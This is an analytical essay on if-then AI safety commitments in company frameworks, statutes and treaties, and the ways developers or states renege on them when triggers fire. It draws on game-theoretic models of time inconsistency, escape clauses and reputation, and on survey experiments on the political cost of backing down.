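# Reneging on conditional AI safety obligations when their triggers fire

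## What a conditional safety obligation is and how a party can escape it

A conditional safety obligation binds an AI developer or a state to take a stated safety measure if an AI model turns out to have a stated ability. Until then, the party may carry on as before. Writers on AI policy usually call such a promise an if-then commitment. Since 2023, companies have used these promises to set out how they will handle catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon.

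Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI published one that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to having one. According to the UK government, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would define in advance. The pledge, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, also requires each company to set out the process it will follow when a model reaches a threshold. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced such a policy, known as a safety framework.

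### Trigger, firing and response

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The commitment applies if a model could talk a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon with a more than 10 percent chance of success. The person is assumed to have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no relevant expertise. The developer may then offer the model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. It must also store the model's weights where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who has them can run the model and remove its refusals.) A developer that cannot do both must not deploy the model or even keep it,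 which probably means pausing further development once warning signs appear.

The weapon-making ability is the trigger, the condition that brings the promised measure into force. In a safety framework, this kind of trigger is a capability threshold. The response is the set of limits on release and storage, backed by the pause. The trigger fires when the evidence meets the condition as it stood when the party made the promise.

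The obligation has to depend on evidence because nobody can observe the trigger directly. A decisive test would require novices to build and release a real weapon with the model's help. Evaluators can approximate this with laboratory tasks on a harmless substitute, but they mostly use sets of questions that are easier than the real task. A poor score suggests that the model is far from the trigger, but a good score is much weaker evidence that the model has reached it. Developers therefore add a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the model is close to having the ability. Anthropic's 2023 policy scheduled tests at every fourfold increase in effective computing power and aimed for a buffer that covered a sixfold increase.

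In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models would help people make biological weapons. Whether this fired a trigger depends on where the trigger's text put the burden of proof. Failing to rule out the ability satisfies a trigger worded "we cannot rule out that the model can", but not one worded "the model can".

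*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) shows that companies' responses differ at least as much as their triggers. At the "Critical" level, Meta committed to stop development, and OpenAI committed to halt it until its safeguards meet a higher standard. At NVIDIA, the top risk score leads to a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee, and the company gives its own AI ethics committee as an example. Keeping the promise in full could therefore mean a brief delay for one company and the loss of a product for another.

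### Why people who disagreed about the danger could agree

In 2023 some people in the field wanted an immediate moratorium on AI development, while others thought it much too early to worry. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by the nonprofit METR, presented if-then commitments to both groups as desirable "under both high and low estimates of risk". The groups could agree on what should happen if a model acquired a dangerous ability without agreeing on when, or whether, one would. People who expected dangerous models soon could also expect strong safeguards soon. As Karnofsky pointed out in the Carnegie Endowment primer, people who expected such models only in the distant future, or never, would be committing to little beyond running the tests. Neither group had to accept the most burdensome measures until there was evidence of dangerous abilities.

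This made the coalition broad, but its signatures somewhat uninformative. A sceptic's signature shows that they think the trigger will not fire, and is only weak evidence of whether they would meet the obligation if it did.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) set out supporters' further reasons in retrospect. A published standard would push a company to build safeguards in time, since falling short would be embarrassing. Voluntary practice would give regulators something tested to copy. Linking abilities to threats would help people agree on what the risks were. He wrote that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. Readers of the 2024 primer could reasonably have thought it was, because the primer's opening definition includes the words "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development".

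But the primer also allowed for a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards because of what rivals have done. Karnofsky's sample wording releases a developer once some actor outside the commitments is close to building more capable models. Under METR's stricter version, the developer must first have exhausted other ways of preventing the risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It must then tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe.

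### Who may change the promise

An if-then commitment may be worded much the same way in a company policy, a contract, a statute or a treaty, but the power to change it differs among them.

A company can rewrite its own policy. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes a later version of Anthropic's policy, under which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies. No regulator, customer or rival has a vote. Changing a contract requires the other side's agreement, so a customer who bargained for a safeguard can refuse to give it up or ask for payment in return. Only the legislature can amend a statute, though it may let an agency set some of the detail. The developer can lobby for a change, but the rule binds it in the meantime. States amend a treaty by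 agreement, but many treaties let a single state leave after giving notice. That right to leave would matter for the conditional AI safety treaty proposed in *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, which would extend if-then commitments from companies to governments.

Some rules mix these forms. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) explains that the European Union's Code of Practice and California's frontier AI law let developers rewrite their frameworks but impose duties when they do.

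A company that can amend its own safety policy at the next board meeting gains little by violating it openly. If the obligation is in a statute, the company can't amend it, so to avoid the required response it must either disobey or interpret the text in its own favor.

### Four ways out

A party reneges when it escapes a response that is due, and it can do this in four ways. An AI developer might promise, "If tests show that a model can break into a power company's control systems without human help, we will not release it until outside experts have spent 60 days trying to make it do so and failed."

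| Route | What the party does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-performance | Leaves the text alone and does not carry out the response | The tests show the ability, and the developer releases the model the following week with no outside trial. |
| Reinterpretation | Keeps the text but reads the trigger or the response so that less is due | The developer gives the model to 200,000 customers and maintains that a "preview" is not a release. |
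| Goalpost-moving | Amends the trigger or the response when firing is near or has happened | Ten days before the results are due, the developer cuts the trial from 60 days to five. |
| Withdrawal | Leaves the agreement or abolishes the promise by a lawful or declared act | The developer announces that it has retired the policy, and releases the model. |

Outsiders can see a withdrawal, and can find an amendment if they keep the old version, but reinterpretation leaves no trace in the text. It can also happen earlier, when a developer that judges its own models reads the test results, and the developer may never conclude that a model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, described feeling an enormous pull towards finding that a model had not reached one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had would have committed the company to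 a unilateral pause or slowdown. He did not think that the company had made unreasonable calls. His account is still good evidence that the incentive exists, since he had no obvious motive to invent it, though he was using it to argue for a looser policy.

### Telling revision from reneging

Moving the goalposts and correcting a policy in good faith can look identical on paper, because both replace a demanding sentence with a milder one. Some correction was to be expected. Hardly anyone had discussed policies of this kind before late 2023, and the Carnegie Endowment primer described work on them as "experimenting and prototyping", much of which might look ill-conceived after another year or two. Anthropic called its commitments an early iteration, OpenAI called its framework a living document, and Google DeepMind called its own exploratory. Two years on, Bengio and colleagues still found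 no clear method for defining an acceptable level of risk or for linking a model's abilities to such a level.

Karnofsky's retrospective is more specific about what the early authors got wrong, though he is an interested party because he led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy that he was defending. The early authors had imagined a single line that a model would visibly cross. In May 2025, Anthropic instead found that it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its model was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The early authors had also based the required safeguards on what would make the risk low in theory, and paid less attention to whether a company could build them in time. One such safeguard is security against the best-equipped state attackers. The research organisation RAND,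 whose security levels several frameworks use, considers this highest level currently unachievable.

A mistaken threshold does damage if nobody is allowed to change it. Staff follow its wording and lose sight of its purpose, or they concentrate on one defence and neglect duller, more useful ones. Karnofsky therefore wanted readers to judge each change on its merits, with no presumption for or against it.

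Several commenters in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected. One argued that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time. Another agreed that everybody had expected the safeguards to change as knowledge grew, but saw a difference between that and removing the if-then structure itself, which people had relied on when choosing their careers. Karnofsky replied that a completely new kind of policy should change dramatically, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

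A promise that a company can amend still has some force if each change requires the company to win a board vote, publish the new text and defend it in public, so the claim that such a promise is no commitment is too strong. The distinction between safeguards and structure is more defensible. Poor knowledge of biology is a good reason to rewrite a biology threshold, but dropping the duty to respond at any threshold needs a different argument, usually one about competitors.

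Four questions help to decide whether a party kept its promise, revised it or reneged on it:

1. Did the evidence meet the trigger as first written?
2. Did the party perform the full response on time?
3. If the text changed, how close was firing?
4. Did the change follow the promised procedure, and did it rest on reasons that would have held with the trigger still remote?

A party's compliance has to be judged against the original wording of its trigger, because a party that amends the trigger early enough will always comply with the current version. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* goes further and proposes holding today's models to the triggers that people would have written a few years ago, such as in 2020. This is a useful check on how far everyone's sense of alarm has drifted, but it can't test for reneging because nobody made those promises.

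A developer must perform a conditional safety obligation in full and on time. A safeguard introduced two months after the release is late even if it is excellent, and a developer that lifts a continuing safeguard while the danger persists is no longer meeting its obligation.

It is harder to establish how close a trigger is to firing. The best signs are a developer's own forecasts and early-warning tests, and outsiders may see neither. Karnofsky said one reason for revising Anthropic's policy when he did was that a last-minute change might teach other developers that they can scrap a commitment once it becomes inconvenient. That is a fair point, but a developer usually sees its own trigger coming before anyone else does, so it can also revise a commitment early because it expects the commitment to become inconvenient.

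The reasons for an amendment therefore need examining as well as its date. If a developer finds that its test rewards memorised answers and is a poor measure of skill, that is as good a reason to amend the obligation five days before the trigger fires as five years before. The objection that the safeguards would delay a launch becomes urgent only as the trigger nears, and the party had already agreed to accept that delay. A proper procedure guards against changes that are "rushed or opaque", in METR's phrase. It cannot guarantee good reasons, especially where the company wrote the procedure, because a board can follow every step and still approve a bad amendment.

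The argument from competitors is the hardest to classify. It can arise well before a trigger is near: METR raised it in 2023, in the same post that set out what such a policy should contain. Whether a developer that uses the argument is breaking its promise therefore depends largely on the original text. If the promise included a competitor clause with conditions, a developer that meets those conditions is keeping its promise, even if the result is unwelcome. A developer that cites its rivals but never tells the authorities that its work has become unsafe has used the clause without meeting its conditions. If the original text had no such clause, adding one when the trigger is close to firing is goalpost-moving, even if the reasoning about rivals is sound.

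Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, defend open revision on different grounds. They think a company that will not follow a pause commitment does better to drop it publicly and explain why than to keep it. They also prefer this to invoking a competitor clause, which would tempt the company to understate how much risk it was adding. This is sensible advice for a company that has already decided not to pause. Outsiders get a more accurate picture of what the company will do, but they still lose the safeguard they were promised.

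## Why a promise that was cheap to make becomes costly to keep

A developer benefits as soon as it publishes a safety framework. Regulators may hold off, researchers who care about safety may apply for jobs, and customers may trust the company more. The burden of carrying out the promised response comes only if a trigger fires, perhaps years later, when the developer has already had the benefit. Keeping the promise can therefore be part of the developer's best plan when it publishes the framework but against its interests by the time the trigger fires, even if its goals haven't changed. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent.

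### The flood plain

The standard account is *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Kydland and Prescott. One of its examples is a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to live. If people do build there, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. If the government could bind itself to leave the plain unprotected, nobody would build there and floods would do little harm. But people can see that it would relent, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. Although the government makes the best available choice at every step, the result is worse than it would have been under a rigid rule.

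Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if the choice at each date is the best one, taking past decisions as given and assuming that policymakers will choose in the same way later. The best overall plan usually fails this test. What people do early depends on what they expect the policymaker to do later, but once they have acted, the policymaker has no reason to consider that influence. Even a policymaker who weighs the whole future correctly can therefore end up abandoning the best plan. The same argument applies under uncertainty, where a plan can name a different action for each thing the policymaker might observe. An if-then commitment is a plan of this kind, so making a promise conditional does not protect it from time inconsistency.

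People on the flood plain foresee what the government will do, so the government gains nothing from its threat. The developer's case is different because outsiders know much less about how the developer would behave once the trigger fires, and they may reward it for a promise it will not keep.

### A model of signing and performing

A small model shows who signs and who performs. It has five quantities:

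- b is the benefit of signing, which the party gets whether or not the trigger ever fires.
- p is the party's own estimate of the probability of firing.
- C is the cost of the response.
- H is the harm to itself that the party thinks the response averts.
- L is what the party loses if it reneges.

A party that means to perform expects to bear a net cost of C − H with probability p, so it signs if the benefit of signing, b, is greater than p(C − H). Once the trigger has fired, the party already has b, and p no longer matters. It now performs only if the cost of reneging, L, is at least the net cost of performing, C − H.

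Suppose a sceptic has b = 5, p = 0.02, C = 100, H = 10 and L = 30, in arbitrary units. Its expected cost is 0.02 × 90 = 1.8, which is less than b, so it signs. If the trigger fires, it reneges, because performing has a net cost of 90 and reneging costs 30. A worried party with p = 0.5, H = 80 and the same other values would perform, because its net cost would be only 20. But its expected cost at the time of signing is 0.5 × 20 = 10, which is more than b, so it declines to sign.

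| Party (b = 5, C = 100, L = 30) | p | H | Expected cost | Signs? | Net cost after firing | Performs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.02 | 10 | 1.8 | Yes | 90 | No |
| Worried party | 0.5 | 80 | 10 | No | 20 | It would have |
| Party that thinks the danger unlikely but grave | 0.02 | 80 | 0.4 | Yes | 20 | Yes |

A party would take the safety measure even without a promise if H is above C, and it breaks the promise if C − H is above L. So with these values of C and L, the promise changes what a party does only if the party puts H between 70 and 100.

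The sceptic may have signed in good faith. It put the chance of the trigger firing at 2 percent, so it had little reason to work out what it would do afterwards. A party that foresaw its own reneging would find signing even more attractive, because its expected loss would be 0.02 × 30 = 0.6. Outsiders can't tell these two signatories apart. If the 2 percent estimate is right, the trigger never fires for 49 out of 50 such promises, so a long record without breaches is weak evidence that the signatories would perform.

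### What the selection of sceptics depends on

In the example, the wrong party signs, but this result depends on several assumptions. The most doubtful is that b is the same for both parties. A worried party probably cares more about what others do, and its signature may help persuade a rival to sign. If the worried party values the rival's restraint at 7, its b rises to 12, so it signs and would keep its promise.

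The example also pairs a low p with a low H. People who think a dangerous model is unlikely often think the danger is exaggerated too, but someone can hold one belief without the other. The third party in the table expects firing to be rare but takes it very seriously, which makes it an ideal signatory. The example further assumes equal costs. A worried developer may have started on the safeguards years earlier, and if that lowers its C to 85, its expected cost falls to 2.5 and it signs.

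The model therefore predicts that sceptics will be over-represented among signatories, not that only sceptics will sign. This prediction applies where signing brings everyone much the same reward, beliefs about p and H are positively correlated, and nobody has prepared. The voluntary pledges of 2023 and 2024 fit the first condition fairly well, since every company that signed could claim the same credit.

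An entry fee would make the selection of signatories worse. The sceptic gains 3.2 from signing, so it would still join at a flat fee of 3, while the worried party would have one more reason to stay out.

### Firing is news

The main objection to this argument is that when the trigger fires, the sceptic gets evidence of a model with the dangerous ability, which it had thought unlikely. If this raises its H from 10 to 75, its net cost falls to 25. That is less than the 30 it would lose by reneging, so it keeps the promise. A sceptic that foresaw this would have used the higher H when deciding whether to sign, expected a cost of only 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, and had a consistent plan from the start.

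How far H moves depends on the evidence and on what the sceptic doubted. Suppose H was 10 because the sceptic saw a 10 percent chance that the danger was real, and the response would avert harm of 100 if it was. To keep the promise, the sceptic must come to believe that the danger is at least 70 percent likely. By Bayes' rule, the test results would have to be 21 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Results only twice as likely would raise H to about 18, leaving a net cost of 82.

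The evidence so far is closer to the weak kind, since the biology tests of 2025 only failed to rule out a dangerous ability. Someone who thought models would never know enough biology to be dangerous should take that result seriously, but it is almost no evidence against the view that terrorists were never held back by a lack of knowledge.

A trigger firing can also change the developer's estimate of C. A model capable enough to fire a trigger is probably capable enough to sell very well, so the developer may discover that a delay will cost more than it had assumed. If C rises to 150 while H rises to 75, the net cost is 75 and the sceptic still reneges. The objection therefore succeeds against a model in which beliefs never change, but it doesn't show that firing will usually persuade a sceptic to keep the promise.

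### Wrong beliefs and changed incentives

A party can break a promise because it misjudged what keeping it would involve, or because its incentives when the promise comes due differ from those when it made the promise, even though it foresaw everything correctly. The two cases look the same from outside. *Why Do We Procrastinate?* (Breig, Gibson and Shrader, 2020) presents a way to tell similar causes apart in individuals.

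Over two weeks, 209 students divided ten dull tasks a week between Monday and Wednesday evenings. They chose a split on Monday morning and could revise it that evening, just before starting work. They could also accept extra tasks to raise the chance that the morning's choice would be binding. A student might put work off because they give too much weight to the present, or because they were too optimistic about how busy they would be. At the start of the second week, the researchers showed about half of the students a neutral record of their earlier choices.

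This information should lead the optimist to plan more realistically and put off less work. A student who overweights the present will be just as tempted to delay on Monday evening, but may now be more willing to pay for a binding commitment. Breig and colleagues found both effects. Among the students who saw their record and had changed their split in the first week, they attributed the change to wrong beliefs for 39 percent, to overweighting the present for 25 percent and to both for 21 percent. The remaining 15 percent fitted neither explanation. These shares rest on a few dozen students at most and are not estimates for companies. The method is more useful than the numbers because it tests whether a party would behave differently with better information.

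In the model, an error about p can explain why a party signed but not why it reneged, since p no longer affects the decision by then. An error about C or H can explain the reneging. Suppose a developer with H = 10 expected the safeguards to cost 35. It would have sincerely planned to perform at a net cost of 25, then found that the safeguards cost 100. Karnofsky's admission that the people who wrote early safety frameworks paid too little attention to whether companies could build the safeguards in time describes this kind of error. Estimating the cost of the response properly, or rehearsing it, before signing would help. Neither would change the behavior of a party that knew all along that C was 100 and has already had its reward, which would need a higher L to perform.

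The experiment also suggests that sceptical developers are unlikely to ask for binding terms, because optimists expect to do as they planned and see no need to bind themselves. Someone else will therefore have to demand those terms as a condition of the benefit.

### Reputation when the parties meet again

So far L has been a fixed number. In practice much of it is the future value of trust. Suppose that other people's trust is worth v to the developer in each period, that the developer loses it for good by reneging, and that δ is the weight it puts on the next period relative to this one. Its loss is vδ + vδ² + vδ³ and so on, which adds up to

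L = vδ/(1 − δ).

With v = 12, the penalty L is 108 at δ = 0.9 and 48 at δ = 0.8. The sceptic's net cost is 90, so it keeps its promise at δ = 0.9 and reneges at δ = 0.8. It breaks even at a δ of about 0.88. A modest drop in patience cuts the penalty by more than half, so reputation is a less dependable safeguard than it looks in calm periods.

The formula also holds only if everyone notices the breach and nobody ever forgives it. If trust returns after five periods, L at δ = 0.9 is about 44 rather than 108. If outsiders instead have only a 50% chance of noticing, L is 54. A developer that wants to escape its promise will choose the route with the smallest expected loss, which favours quiet reinterpretation over an announced withdrawal. Experiments on backing down offer some evidence about the size of v.

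### When the race looks decisive

δ covers more than patience. It also reflects the chance that there will be a next period in which trust is worth having. A developer may believe that the race to build the most powerful AI will soon produce a permanent winner. It may then expect that the winner will hardly need anyone's trust and that the loser will get little use out of it. If a developer with a δ of 0.9 comes to see a 30 percent chance in each period that the race will end, its effective δ falls to 0.63 and L falls from 108 to about 20.

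The same belief raises C. A three-month delay in an ordinary market costs roughly three months of sales, but in a race for a prize worth 1,000, a delay that lowers the chance of winning by 20 percentage points adds 200 to the cost. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with this structure. In each round, players who choose the unsafe action move 1.5 steps ahead, while those who choose the safe action pay 1 and move one step. The game lasts nine rounds on average, with a δ of 0.8 once five rounds have passed. Each round has a prize of 4 and the race has a prize of 100, so even a player who won every round would usually earn far less from the rounds than from winning the race.

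Whether a state gains by defecting also depends on how soon others detect it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models two states that have agreed to limit AI development, and sets the value of continued cooperation at 1. Suppose winning the race is worth 2, losing it is worth nothing, and an uncontrolled race has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe for both. If the other side detects the breach quickly, the first state to defect has about an even chance of winning. Defection is then worth 0.5 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.8, less than cooperation. If slow detection raises the chance of winning to 80 percent, defection is worth 1.28, more than cooperation.

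Racing is still not inevitable, because a race can also raise H. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's models get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When this risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern in which neither firm would gain by changing course alone. When the risk is high, restraint is the only equilibrium. In between, both are equilibria, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Restraint is easier to sustain when firms give more weight to the future, and harder when they can hide their progress for a while before release, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

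*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. Pausing is in a state's own interest once it thinks losing control would be harmful enough, and the smaller the winner's advantage, the less harmful that loss has to be. The incentive to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level. Under some conditions in the model, both states would rather pause together than race together, but each fears pausing alone.

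That fear shows a weakness in treating H as a property of one party. A developer's pause averts much less harm if a rival builds the same model a month later. A developer that expects its rivals to race will therefore estimate a low H, even if it thinks the technology is extremely dangerous, and may act just as the sceptic would.

### Binding a party while the trigger looks remote

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could reassure adversaries that it would not use advanced AI to overpower them. It defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the promiser will uphold, and it separates signals that work because they are costly from measures that make the promise difficult or impossible to break. For example, a developer could give an outside body technical control over release.

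A deposit works by raising the cost of reneging. Suppose the sceptic must forfeit 60 if it reneges, on top of its original loss of 30. L is now 90, just enough to make it perform. If it sincerely meant to perform, its expected cost is still 1.8, so it has no good reason to refuse. But the deposit deters a party that has the sceptic's H, privately puts p at 0.1, and plans to renege. Without the deposit, this party expects a cost of 3 and signs. With the deposit, it expects a cost of 9 and does not sign.

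While the trigger looks remote, the sceptic is confident that it won't fire, so a deposit seems almost free. Once it fires, the same party would give up a lot to avoid the deposit. A deposit doesn't persuade the worried party to join, though, as that party's expected cost remains 10.

### Paying to escape

An escape clause takes the opposite approach and lets a party suspend its obligation for a fee. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) analyses clauses that allow a government to suspend a trade concession without violating the agreement. Governments cannot foresee how hard domestic firms will press for protection. In each period of the model, a government learns how strong that pressure is. It can then keep its concession, pay a fee k to suspend it for that period, or defect and end cooperation.

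The government keeps its concession if the temptation to break it is smaller than the fee. If the temptation is larger, the government pays the fee, as long as it is no higher than a ceiling K. At K, paying and staying in the agreement is worth as much as leaving permanently. K has the same role as L in the simpler model, but its formula also accounts for later escapes by both sides. Like L, K falls when governments care less about the future.

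The earlier sceptic at δ = 0.8 faces a net cost of 90, with L = 48. It will pay a fee of 40 to keep a reputation worth 48, but it will renege rather than pay 60. A fee above L therefore goes unpaid, and the agreement works as if it had no escape clause. A fee that was well chosen at signing can also become too high. If the race then starts to look decisive and L drops to 20, the developer will no longer pay the 40.

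If the fee is below the ceiling, no court has to collect it. Rosendorff and Milner show that governments pay voluntarily because paying preserves their standing, and the institution only has to tell the others who has paid. The fee also means that a government must pay to make a claim that outsiders can't check. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) studies agreements among governments that each know their own political pressures but not those of others. Developers are in much the same position, since only they know how much a delay would hurt them.

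If a promise is too easy to escape, parties will abandon it whenever keeping it is even slightly inconvenient. A competitor clause with no conditions lets them escape without penalty. METR's stricter version imposes some burden, because it requires them to lobby and to warn the authorities.

Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. Such a clause can help persuade the worried party to sign if its costs are uncertain. Suppose that its net cost after firing is equally likely to be 4 or 36. Without an escape clause, it expects to lose 8.5 even if it plans to renege when the cost is 36, so it won't sign for a benefit of 5. With an escape fee of 14, it would perform when the cost is 4 and pay the fee when the cost is 36. Its expected cost is then 0.5 × (2 + 7) = 4.5, so it signs.

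The drawback of an escape clause is that paying the fee does not prevent the harm. A government that raises a tariff can compensate exporters and later lower it again, but a developer that releases a dangerous model's weights can't take them back, and the people at risk may never receive any of the money. Escape clauses are therefore better suited to obligations whose breach does limited, reversible damage than to those with the most serious triggers.

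### Partial performance and renegotiation

A promise can also be partly broken. *Promises, Promises…* (Carrillo and Dewatripont, 2001) starts with a person who, when the time comes to work, gives too little weight to later benefits. Its results also hold for parties with ordinary preferences whose contracts are incomplete, such as a worker who receives a fixed wage before starting. A developer that has already benefited from its safety framework is in a similar position.

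Their model explains why a rational party might promise more than it will deliver. Suppose the ideal effort is 1, but a person would make an effort of only 0.5 without a promise. If the penalty for falling short starts at almost nothing and grows with the gap, the best promise in one of their examples is 0.8. The person then delivers 0.6, so even the broken promise does some good. In another example, even a small shortfall carries a substantial penalty, and the person promises 1 and delivers it. Observers who forgive a safeguard for being slightly late or weak should therefore expect it to be late or weak.

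A party that would find a promise hard to keep may also make the same promise as one that would find it easy, so that others cannot tell them apart. People relying on the promise then plan for something between the two, and they rely on it less as the share of parties that would find it hard to keep rises. Sceptics who sign safety pledges may therefore make signing less useful to developers who intend to keep them.

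Renegotiation is harder to guard against because the person who is supposed to enforce the promise consents to it. In Carrillo and Dewatripont's model, a monitor can check any work done in the last few periods, but each meeting is also a chance to agree that the worker may do less. If the monitor can look back three periods, the pair should meet every fourth period. The worker then makes the extra effort when the job falls between meetings, which is three times out of four, and negotiates out of it when the job falls in a meeting period. If they met every period, monitoring would achieve nothing.

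This result depends on the monitor also preferring to relax the standard when it is time to enforce it. That is true of a board that shares the company's commercial interests but less true of a regulator with a legal duty to enforce the rule, so the argument is no reason for regulators to inspect less often.

A large penalty doesn't stop a developer from reneging if the customer who can enforce the contract can also agree to cancel the obligation. Suppose that the contract sets the penalty L at 200, that performing would cost the developer a net 90, and that the customer would lose only 20 if the developer skipped the safeguard. Both are better off if the developer pays the customer anything between 20 and 90 to cancel the obligation, so they will probably do so. The people the safeguard would have protected have no say. Contracts should therefore let only someone who represents those people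 waive a safety obligation, or let nobody waive it.

Kydland and Prescott proposed a remedy that works against both renegotiation and goalpost-moving. They wanted rules simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and institutions that make the rules slow to change. They suggested, for example, that new rules for monetary and fiscal policy take effect only after two years. If a safety framework had the same delay, a developer that amended a trigger would still be bound by the old one if it fired within the next two years. A mistaken threshold would also stay in force for two years after the developer amended it. Kydland and Prescott allowed faster changes in emergencies, and a developer whose trigger has just fired while a rival is close behind will claim an emergency.

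## Experiments on broken promises and backing down

Once a trigger has fired, a party keeps its promise only if it would lose at least as much by reneging (L) as it would lose, on net, by performing. History is a poor guide to the size of L. Leaders who expect heavy punishment for breaking a promise tend not to make it, so the broken promises on record come disproportionately from leaders who had little to lose. Political scientists avoid this problem with survey experiments that randomly vary whether an imaginary president made a promise and whether the president kept it. "Audience cost" is their term for the support a leader loses at home by making a threat and then backing down.

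### How much approval an empty threat costs

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used surveys of Americans to provide the first direct evidence that leaders lose public approval when they back down from threats. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. In some versions, the president stayed out of the conflict. In others, the president threatened to use force, the invasion continued, and the president did nothing. Approval was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat than when the president stayed out. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72 percent objected that the president had said one thing and done another.

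Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, extended this design to promises of restraint. In the summer of 2014 they recruited 2,226 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The sample was younger, more male and better educated than the American public. In half of the versions the president threatened to send troops unless the invader stopped, and in the other half the president promised to stay out. The threat is an if-then commitment, and its trigger always fires because the attack continues in every version.

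| President's promise | What the president did | Reason given | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | Stayed out | None | 51% |
| Stay out | Sent troops | None | 41% |
| Stay out | Sent troops | New information | 51% |
| Send troops if the attack continues | Sent troops | None | 53% |
| Send troops if the attack continues | Stayed out | None | 29% |
| Send troops if the attack continues | Stayed out | New information | 65% |

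To isolate the effect of the broken promise, Levy and colleagues compared presidents who took the same action after making different statements. Approval of presidents who stayed out was 22 points lower if they had threatened to intervene. Approval of presidents who sent troops was 12 points lower if they had promised not to. Worry that other countries would not believe future American promises explained more of the drop in approval than doubts about the president's competence did, which fits the idea that much of L is the future value of trust.

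A safety promise is a promise of restraint, like the promise to stay out, but it is conditional, like the threat. Levy and colleagues suggest that the penalty for an empty threat may have been larger because the threat specified what would set off the response. Anyone could therefore see that the president had not followed through, whereas people may have understood the promise to stay out as applying only "at this time". If that is right, a precise trigger raises L, but they did not test this explanation. The penalty for breaking a promise of restraint may also be unstable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in the summer of 2021, which again found a penalty for empty threats but none for sending troops after promising to stay out.

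The 22 points also compare backing down with having said nothing, which is no longer an option once a president has made a threat. The president can then fight, with 53 percent approval, or back down, with 29 percent. That 24-point gap is the domestic reward for keeping the promise, and the president must weigh it against the losses from a war. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, criticized Tomz for leaving out this comparison, which made it hard to say whether audience costs were large enough to make threats credible. They ran two large experiments on representative samples and measured approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. Levy and colleagues told respondents nothing about casualties or whether the intervention succeeded, so their 24 points are closer to a measure of L than to a prediction of what a president would do.

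### Disliking the promise or its breach

Experiments on backing down usually compare a president who threatens force and then backs down with one who stays out. The first president has broken a promise, but has also threatened force, which some people dislike whatever happens next. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the two effects by adding a president who carried out the threat. On a seven-point approval scale, the president who backed down scored 1.36 points below the one who stayed out. Of this, 0.56 points were a penalty for belligerence and 0.80 for inconsistency. The usual comparison therefore overstated the penalty for breaking the promise by about two-thirds.

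*The Generalizability of IR Experiments* reports a repeat of the experiment, run in early 2023 in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. Respondents in all seven countries penalized inconsistency, by 0.85 points on average, almost the same as in the original. The penalty ranged from 0.20 points in Israel to 1.96 in Nigeria. The belligerence penalty did not replicate. Germans and Israelis punished the more forceful president, Nigerians and Americans rewarded that president, and the average effect was indistinguishable from zero.

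Much of this variation depends on what people thought of using force. Those who wanted the president to act were angrier when the president didn't. Across the seven countries, the estimated penalty for inconsistency rose from about 0.4 points among the most dovish respondents to about 1.35 among the most hawkish.

If people react to AI companies in the same way, L will depend on the audience. A customer who thought a promised pause was foolish will hardly mind if the company drops it, while a safety researcher who joined because of the promise may resign. A company can therefore lose a lot of trust among the people who care most about its promise and very little among those who pay for its products. The broad early support for if-then commitments is also less useful for enforcement, because the sceptics who supported them have little reason to punish a breach.

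### An excuse can remove the penalty

In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, some respondents learned that the president had received new information suggesting that intervention was not in the country's interest, and that military experts agreed. Approval for backing down then rose from 29 to 65 percent. This was 14 points higher than approval for a president who promised to stay out and did so, and 12 points higher than approval for one who carried out the threat.

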